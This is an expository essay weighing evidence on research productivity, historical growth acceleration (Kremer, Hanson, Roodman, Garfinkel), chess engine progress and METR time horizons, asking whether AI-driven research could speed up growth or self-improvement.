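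The measure of progress can be wrong too. Total factor productivity is what remains after economists subtract the contributions of labor and capital, so it depends on how they estimate those contributions. One estimate of its growth in China between 1978 and 2004 is 3.6% a year, while another, based on a different history of Chinese output, is near zero. American records are less controversial. Transistor density and crop yields avoid this problem because people can measure them directly.

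### Is a constant percentage the right standard?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, asked why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. An industry that adds the same amount every year makes steady progress by an everyday standard, but its percentage growth falls. Adding 10 is 10% growth for an industry at 100 but only 5% at 200. If the number of researchers stayed the same, an economist using the percentage benchmark would say that research productivity had halved.

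For chips, the choice reverses the conclusion. In 2014, the industry added about three million times as many transistors per unit area as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort, so the absolute gain per researcher was about 165,000 times as large. The same is true whenever β is between 0 and 1.

The choice between percentage and absolute growth matters much less for the economy as a whole. With β at 3.1, when productivity doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can achieve falls to about 12% of its former rate and the absolute gain falls to about 23% of its former size, so returns diminish by either measure. Percentages are still more useful for takeoff, because an AI workforce would also grow by doublings.

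### Have ideas become harder to find, or harder to use?

Growth per unit of research effort can fall because research leads to fewer ideas or because ideas lead to less growth, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. A more recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), separates the two by using patents as a measure of ideas. Its 2025 version describes the data, which follow patenting at every US firm over 46 years.

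They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. A given percentage increase in research input also brought at least as large an increase in patents as before. The relationship between a firm's patent growth and its growth in output per worker stayed positive and fairly steady, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. On this evidence, firms' research has kept contributing to growth as before, and the slowdown has another cause.

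Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that an enormous number of AI researchers is the obvious remedy if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, as Bloom and his co-authors argue, but that producing many more ideas may do little for the economy if the constraint is elsewhere.

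Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can make firms file more patents even if they discover nothing more. Fort and her co-authors looked separately at high-quality patents and found little sign of a decline common to all firms, which reduces this worry but doesn't eliminate it.

If they are right, the low r for the US economy partly measures how well firms turn discoveries into sales, so it is weaker evidence that discoveries became harder. The results for chips and crops do not depend on sales or patents. A software-driven intelligence explosion would not depend directly on sales either, since an algorithm that speeds up AI research helps the laboratory that finds it even if no one else buys it. Difficulty turning ideas into growth therefore matters more for whether AI transforms the economy than for whether AI can improve itself.

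### Thorstad's argument from fishing

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives falling research productivity as one of five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest take much longer to catch because they are deeper and warier.

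His examples resemble those of Bloom and his co-authors. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Those figures imply that research productivity fell by nearly half in twenty years. He treats Moore's law as the most relevant example because faster chips have been important to AI progress.

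Thorstad grants that AI systems would be better at managing the growing stock of knowledge than humans, who spend more and more time learning what earlier researchers discovered. But he argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it. Even a slight decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would eventually become very large.

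Thorstad is right that difficulty compounds, but research effort compounds too. Suppose AI software doubles in quality 20 times, improving about a million times, and AI research effort rises in proportion. With the chip value of β, 0.2, each further percentage gain becomes only 16 times as hard to achieve, while a million times as much effort is available. With β at 3.1, each gain becomes about 5 × 10^18 times as hard, and a million times the effort is far too little. His argument works only if research productivity falls faster than research effort grows, and in the case he considers most relevant, it did not. He himself notes that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply.

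Thorstad argues more convincingly against extending the chip figures far into the future. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with Turing's achievements, and Thorstad objects that evidence from one early moment cannot show that high returns will last. The same is true of 43 years of chip-making. He points out that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, or think it already has. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

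Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. The result for chess and Go depends on the scale, since ratings in both games are logarithmic, but the choice of scale is a less plausible explanation for the result in weather forecasting.

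Computing power is also only one of the things researchers can improve. Yudkowsky gives an example from chess. The computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion calculations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a machine that performed 2.4 billion, so better software gained about 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power. A trend in computing power cannot measure the returns to software research, but this doesn't refute the survey, because better software takes research too.

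### When the researchers change

In reply to arguments from past technology, Yudkowsky argues that AI systems, unlike people, could use their discoveries to improve their own brains. People invented agriculture, science and computers with brains of roughly the same size and design, so a growth curve from that history might not continue once AI systems do the research.

Yudkowsky had raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed a $1,000 computer becoming as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once computers were more intelligent than their designers. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue because of superintelligent machines. When pressed, he seemed to suggest that chip-making might become harder at exactly the rate that its designers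 became more intelligent. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this coincidence. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so if the engineers think faster, the chips should improve faster.

He connects the dispute to the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern may break down when policy changes, because the pattern depends on how people behaved under the old policy. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers would begin to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and unemployment would return to its earlier level. Moore's law could similarly depend on the speed of human engineers.

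Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with chips that double in speed every 18 months. If the researchers run on those chips, the next doubling takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, so the calculated speed becomes infinite after three years. He offers this only as a reason to expect faster progress than human researchers make, not as a forecast.

The calculation assumes that chips get no harder to improve, apart from what the original trend already includes. That trend also includes the effect of a growing workforce, which must be removed if the number of researchers stays fixed and only their speed increases. The chip value of β can correct for this. Each doubling of speed then doubles research effort but makes the next doubling about 15% harder, so the time per doubling falls from 18 months to about 10 and then 6, and the total is about 42 months instead of 36.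 If chips were as hard to improve as US productivity, with β at 3.1, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take more than six years and the third more than 27.

The researchers reinvest everything they discover in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. Steady exponential progress is possible at any value of r if people keep adding researchers fast enough. US productivity, for example, grew fairly steadily for decades with an r that was probably well below 1. Yudkowsky argues that if difficulty rises along any regular curve steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have improved computers exponentially. That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed constant, but it grew. His argument is stronger for chips because, as he had observed, their power grew faster than the effort put into them.

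The Lucas critique is therefore a good objection to projecting the old rate of progress past the point where AI takes over the research. Research effort might then rise much faster than human populations or budgets ever allowed. But the extra effort wouldn't make ideas easier to find, and an old estimate of β could still be right after the researchers change, because β describes the problem they are working on. AI researchers would also start from the level of difficulty that human researchers had already reached.

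More capable researchers may find new methods as well as work faster. A short forum post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, argues that people get better at finding ideas even as ideas become harder to find, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. In Thorstad's pond, better equipment would count as extra effort, since the fish are no easier to catch with the old rod. But a new method can also open another pond, giving researchers a new set of ideas to pursue. The open-source chess program Stockfish improved gradually from 2013, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. AI researchers might find such methods more often than people do. However, chip designers and plant breeders also adopted new methods during the decades in the table, so the estimates of β for those fields already include the effect of such discoveries at the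 rate humans made them.

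## How did past growth speed up although ideas got harder to find?

Growth sped up over most of human history, even though falling research productivity seems to imply that it should slow down. A million years ago, the human population took more than 200,000 years to double; in the 1960s, it was doubling about every 34 years. Technology must have improved faster and faster to feed so many people, but there is no reason to think inventions became easier to make.

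The usual explanation is a feedback loop between population and ideas. More people had more ideas, and ideas such as new crops and tools let the same land feed more people. Because the population kept growing, progress could speed up even if each idea took more work than the last. That loop ended, but AI would create a similar one if better AI led to more AI researchers.

### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modeled this feedback using two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology raises incomes only for a while, because the population then grows until there is so little land per person that income falls back to its old level. According to this theory, as Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, technological progress before industrialization eventually led to a larger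 population but not a significantly richer one.

The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it.

If p is population, A is technology and the amount of land is fixed, the two assumptions become:

income per person = A / p^(1−α)

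growth rate of A = g · p

Here g is research productivity per person, and 1−α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third. If income per person always returns to the same level, population p must rise with the cube of technology A, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3gp. This means a population of two billion grows twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a population of one billion. Under ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate would not depend on population size.

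### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested this prediction against estimates of world population, some of which appear below. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next estimate in his full list.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
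| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 279 years |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 155 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Across all 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. A straight line through the data passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. For the population of 1900, the line gives a growth rate of 0.85%, very close to the estimated 0.83%. For 1980, it gives 2.3%, well above the actual 1.8%, because growth had begun to slow.

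The fit does not show that the extra people caused the extra growth. Each invention may have made the next one easier, and population may have grown as a result. Kremer calculated that, to match the population record without any effect of population on ideas, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold whenever technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

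### Regions separated by rising seas

A second test compares regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges that had joined Asia to the Americas and Australia to Tasmania. Until about 1500, people in each region had almost no access to ideas from the others. If Kremer is right, the largest region, which started with the most people, should have progressed the fastest.

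| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the skill. On Flinders Island, which was smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

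This is better evidence of causation than the worldwide trend, but there are only four or five cases. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so its people may have had an advantage besides their numbers. The model's numerical predictions are less accurate than its ranking of the landmasses. The Americas had over six times as many people per square kilometer as the model predicts, and the value of g that gives the right density for Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500 would make their population infinite about 70 years later. Kremer calls the assumptions behind this calculation heroic, and suggests that differences in land quality and poor estimates of early population explain some of the errors.

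### How much harder can ideas get?

In Kremer's simplest model, ideas don't get harder to find, so a fixed population would improve technology by the same percentage every year. He also considered a more general version, proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas can get harder to find. This version uses the same growth equation as the rest of this subject, with research effort E proportional to population.

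Suppose that λ is 1, so researchers do not get in each other's way. Each doubling of technology multiplies the population, and therefore research effort, by eight. If β is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so it comes four times as fast. If β is 2, it takes four times as much effort and comes twice as fast. Growth stops accelerating only when β reaches 3, because the effort required then also rises eightfold.

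The population feedback accelerates growth if r, the ratio of λ to β, is greater than land's share of output. With a share of one third, doubling technology makes the population eight times as large, so r only has to be above 0.33. The threshold for AI software research is 1, because doubling software quality is assumed only to double the AI workforce. Past acceleration therefore doesn't show that returns to research were ever high enough for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

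In one calculation, Kremer combined ancient and modern growth and estimated a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. These figures imply that ideas were getting harder to find, but that r was 2. The estimates of r for the modern US economy were much lower, at 0.25 to 0.32. With those values and a land share of one third, Kremer's model would produce roughly steady or slowing growth, and the past acceleration would need another explanation. But if people also invest in buildings, tools and animals as the economy grows, land's share might be only a tenth, and even an r of 0.25 would be enough for growth to accelerate. The answer depends on r and land's share, which nobody can measure for the ancient world.

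### Hanson's separate phases

Robin Hanson divided the same history into phases. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he estimated total world output over two million years and fitted three exponential curves to it, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles at regular intervals within each phase, and growth speeds up only when one phase replaces another.

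| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the phase before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | about 140 times |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brain, so it is not directly comparable with economic output. Hanson included it because the human economy could not begin until an animal had evolved with hands and a human-sized brain. His rate is an average over 550 million years, and growth was faster near the end. Gingerich fitted a steady rise of 52% per million years to hominid skulls, or a doubling every 1.7 million years, which is about 20 times as fast as Hanson's rate.

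The six-year doubling time in the industrial row is the one the economy would eventually reach in Hanson's model. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and in the model the economy was still in the middle of a long transition. A different version of the model, which adds four curves together, gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years.

A new phase may start as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. In 1750 the world economy took about a century to double, but Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since then. In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Paul Christiano described how AI might do the same. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it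 makes up 10% of the total, and 10 points a year or two later. The economy as a whole speeds up even though the automated part grows at a constant rate. Christiano still thought this was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff as he defined it.

Hanson calculated that if a fourth economic phase grew faster than industry by the same factor as in one of the earlier transitions, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his final version, he puts the doubling time in days and calls the evidence weak. That evidence comes from three transitions, one of them from growth in brain size to growth in economic output. His method for dating the next phase also did badly. It assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, which would have started the next phase in 1976 or 1996.

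### Roodman's single curve

Hanson's phases might also be irregularities in a single accelerating trend. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models the growth rate of world output y as a constant times y^B, plus random shocks. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. By this estimate, each doubling of the world economy has raised its growth rate by about 46%.

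The shocks have lasting effects. An epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay every invention that depends on wheels. Actual history is therefore only one of many paths that the same process could have taken, some with long pauses and sudden bursts.

Roodman tested whether the bursts were chance variation. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, the level of output in 1820 was mildly surprising, since the model implied only about a one in ten chance of output that high. In a reply to Garfinkel's post, he wrote that growth may be best seen as episodic after all, and that the episodes might be entirely in the past. But he added that Hanson's phases do not make extreme growth less likely, since another phase might follow the next one within days.

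If nothing changes, output in Roodman's model becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. He does not expect this to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might either grow enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse.

### How good are the early data?

Garfinkel doubts that anyone knows enough about ancient growth to find a trend in it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He examined several other datasets, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates from archeological sites, and found almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution.

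Kremer's own table shows how easily a data error could reverse the pattern. The population grew 2.5-fold from AD 1 to 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the table shows only a 43-fold increase, so growth seems to have accelerated. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million instead of 170 million, however, it grew only 1.7-fold by 1500. At that rate, it would have grown 30-fold over the previous 10,000 years, less than the 64-fold increase that the revised figure implies, so growth would have slowed. A 50% error in one estimate is therefore enough to turn acceleration into deceleration, and Christiano, who defended the accelerating trend, agreed that errors could easily be larger.

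Kremer pointed out that random errors in the data should make a relationship between population and growth harder to detect, but this does not make the trend reliable. His argument holds if the errors are independent, but not if historians filled the gaps using their own beliefs about how populations grow. He found no sign that his main source assumed steady acceleration, but the underlying evidence is thin either way. Hanson's farming phase depends on much of the same data.

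Garfinkel considers it at least as plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscles, moved goods no faster than wind or animals could carry them, educated few people and did almost no organized research. All of this changed within a few centuries. In the discussion, he summarized one account, by the historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing labor-saving machines, and the new machines supported further research.

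Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, since separate causes would normally change at different times and produce a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel answered that the causes did change at about the same time, whatever the reason. He also thought population size explains little about which countries grow fast today. Poor institutions can hold a country back for decades, and growth can surge once they improve.

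Better records from England give some support to each side. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse 2025) estimates that productivity rose by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Growth therefore began well before the factories, but it then sped up within a generation or two. Much of the increase in total output came from the declining importance of land in production rather than from productivity. By contrast, *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts 2020) graphs world output against doubling time and finds that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. This check uses the early data that Garfinkel distrusts, and AI Impacts calls it very crude.

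The same disagreement arises over individual industries. Another participant in the discussion believed that most industries follow an S-curve, in which rapid early progress levels off, so a few large S-curves would explain most of history. Christiano answered that computer chips, batteries, crops and manufacturing have improved fairly continuously for decades. A third participant cited two studies of technology prices with exponential trends lasting 20 or 30 years, though the S-curve proponent thought some of the curves seemed to be levelling off.

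Growth was clearly much faster in 1950 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than before farming. We can't tell from the data whether it accelerated smoothly between those dates. This weakens history as evidence for either a gradual or a sudden takeoff, but growth rates have still risen enormously before. Christiano's answer to whether growth will accelerate again was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered very different from assuming that the future will be like the recent past.

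### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's model implies that it will break down once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep income from rising. With a land share of one third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to hold income steady. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.3% is enough. When it improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%, but the highest rate in Kremer's table is about 2%, so people become richer.

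At low incomes, more money means more children survive. At high incomes, people have fewer children. Kremer's reasons are that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on a child, that women in particular have better-paid alternatives, and that families spend more on each child's education. So once incomes pass a certain level, further progress slows population growth. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% a year by 2019, according to figures Roodman cites. Even in the United Nations' high projection, it falls to 0.7% by 2100.

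*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes how technology and population grew for thousands of years while people remained about equally poor, and then consumption per person rose dramatically in less than two centuries. Before that rise, extra output supported more people, some of whom had new ideas, whereas afterwards it mainly raised consumption.

US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but the number of researchers kept growing because governments and companies employed a larger share of the population in research. This helps explain why US income per person kept rising by about 1.7% a year. But the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. If it stops rising and the population stops growing, research effort becomes constant, and percentage growth then slows for any β above zero.

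### Can copied machines replace births?

Better technology no longer leads to more people, but it could lead to more AI systems that do research. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that human fertility might not limit growth if machines can substitute for human labor. A reader of the online essay *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* likewise argued that because AI systems can copy themselves, population growth would no longer be the main constraint.

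In Ord's model, more computing power or more efficient software can expand the AI workforce without human population growth. Copying an AI system requires only an available computer, while a person takes about twenty years to become a researcher.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Total research could therefore speed up abruptly. Suppose, for illustration, that people do 1,000 units of research a year and AI does one, and that each year the human amount grows by 4% and the AI amount grows tenfold. In the first year, total research grows by about 5%, compared with 4% without AI. After three years, AI does nearly as much research as people. In the fourth year, total research grows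 more than fivefold.

The example assumes that a unit of AI work equals a unit of human work, which is disputed. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas because each has a separate chance of being lucky or clever enough to invent something. Copies of one AI system may duplicate each other's work, so λ could be much lower for them than for people. Developers could vary the copies' instructions and tasks, but nobody knows how closely this would match the variety among human researchers.

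Population size may also matter less than Kremer's simplest model implies. He recognized that China and India had huge populations but low research productivity, and suggested that it might rise with income. Adding researchers does little if they lack equipment, education or good institutions. AI researchers could also run short of computers for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a much smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

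Garfinkel's doubts about the historical trend are a weaker objection here. Even if population never drove steady acceleration, and AI therefore had no old trend to restore, AI labor could still create a new feedback loop, provided that more research effort speeds up discovery. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* discusses how the dispute affects such arguments and describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

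The comparison with population also depends on what AI systems can produce. If better software is the only source of additional AI researchers, r must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. If AI systems and robots could also build factories, power stations and more computers, their numbers would grow with output, as the human population did in Malthus's model. The fixed factor would then be resources such as land and minerals instead of farmland. If a tenth of output went to those resources, the threshold for r in Kremer's formula would be 0.1 instead of 1. Growth could then accelerate even with the low returns to research found in the US economy, but each round would be delayed by construction.

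## Has AI progress slowed near human level, and what has it cost?

If Yudkowsky is right that progress does not suddenly get harder at the human level, AI systems that match people at a task should keep improving at about the same pace. Chess provides the longest test of this, because programs have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and estimates of their strength go back to the 1950s.

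### Chess before and after the human record

Chess Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest any human has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at about 800 in 1957. Programs passed the human record in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, and by 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. The 1957 rating comes from a graph without sources, so the table also shows progress from 1984, when the best program was rated 1,631 according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

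| Period | Best program's rating | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2006 | 800 to 2,902 | 43 |
| 1984 to 2006 | 1,631 to 2,902 | 58 |
| 2006 to 2020 | 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 |

Progress after 2006 was slightly faster than the average since 1957 but about a fifth slower than the average since 1984. Programs did not stay near 2,900 for years, as they would have if progress had stalled near human level. They did not leap past people either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years.

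Progress did slow later, but only after the top program was more than 350 points above the human record. The top rating reached 3,238 in September 2008 and then rose by only about 27 points a year until 2020. Part of the earlier burst came from testers moving to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared.

The rules of chess may explain some of it. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no player's rating will ever pass about 4,000 points, because a game between two perfect players is probably a draw. The 4,000 figure is a guess, and much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions, but draws do limit ratings. A perfect program that won one game in ten against a very strong opponent and drew the rest would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. This limit would not apply to a task where there is always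 room to do better.

The exact year programs passed people is less certain than the trend. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program, warns that ratings are comparable only among players who face each other, and that people and computers have played too few official games to connect their ratings accurately.

Programs took 49 years to get from beginner to the top of the human range, even though the brains of the weakest and strongest human players are almost identical in design. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) explains why we can't infer from the narrow range of human brain designs how long AI will take to cross the range of human ability. Suppose an engineer building a first rocket car has a yard full of finished ones, some of them slow because of a broken fuel tank. Repairing a broken car takes an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done.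 The engineer's own car may be just as slow and still need centuries of work. Similarly, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, people will differ widely however hard it is to design a better brain.

### How much computing power chess took

The steady rise in chess ratings depended on a much steeper rise in computing power. Thorstad relied on a survey by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which found that chess programs in 2019 used about 100 million times as much computing power as the first one did in 1957. Computing power grew by 38% a year while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 242 more points.

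This is mainly because a program has to examine many more positions to look further ahead. If each player always has ten possible moves, the next four moves can go 10,000 ways and the next six can go a million ways. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes experiments in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that looking one move further ahead added about 200 points. Combined with the 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, this implies that looking each extra move ahead took about 6.7 times as much computing.

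The gain from a tenfold increase can also shrink. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move, but the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. A smaller version gained 176 points from the same increase.

Oil exploration gets harder over time as the easier wells run out. Thompson and his co-authors found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the share of BP's wells that found oil by 43 percentage points. With computing power held fixed, the share fell by 14 points a year. At those rates, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate the same.

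Better software contributed to chess too, but researchers disagree about how much. Thompson and his co-authors attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. However, programs and computers improved over the same decades, so fitting a line to ratings and computing power counts some software gains as gains from computing power. The survey cites a study which found that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* avoided this problem by playing old and new versions of the program Stockfish against each other with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30% to 50% of the progress to computing power and 50% to 70% to software.

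These shares imply very different rates of software progress. Computing power grew by 38% a year. If it produced half of the gain in ratings, better software had the same effect as another 38% annual growth in computing power. If it produced only 30%, software had the same effect as slightly more than doubling computing power every year. Under the survey's own slope, computing power accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, so software was equivalent to only about 4% annual growth in computing power.

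### The same progress on different scales

Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord pointed out, so steady progress in chess can look very different on another scale. A player rated 400 points higher scores ten times as much as the opponent, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Every further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten. The table shows a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and improves in steps of 200 rating points, at the average rate of 242 per tenfold increase in computing power.

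| Lead in rating | Odds against the opponent | Share of points won | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 6.7 times |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 45 times |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 300 times |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 2,000 times |

Each row shows the same improvement in rating. The share of points won rises by 26 percentage points, then 15, then 6, then 2, so that column alone makes progress look as if it had almost stopped, but the odds more than triple every time. A percentage cannot go above 100, so any test scored in percentages must show smaller gains as the scores get high, however quickly the system is improving.

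Every doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Returns still diminish, because the odds less than double, but they diminish far less than the ratings suggest. Extra computing power helps less in weather forecasting. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase makes three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate.

### Recent measurements of general AI systems

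Chess is one narrow skill. For general systems, the best-known measure is the task horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds how long a task takes those people when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. In its January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, a small change compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

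The trend has continued since then. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the gains as still exponential. In the original chart, time horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year.

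Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has not slowed either. The research group Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The best score therefore rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year after that.

Neither scale has a point that marks the human level, so neither can test for a slowdown there as directly as chess can. People differ in what they can do in a month, and an AI system may be able to do some month-long tasks long before it can do certain ten-minute ones.

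Equal steps on the time scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises with length much as METR had assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Systems whose horizons grew from 2 to 30 minutes gained less ability than that growth suggests. If horizons have kept doubling at the same rate beyond 30 minutes, ability has been improving faster than before.

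### Where AI is still below people

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Developers can train a system on tasks like these by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times and successful attempts make similar behavior more likely. This method does not require examples written by people, so the system can keep improving past the level of the people who set the tasks. The method is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next.

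The November update includes tasks of this second type, and AI did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. AI systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that AI systems fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure them.

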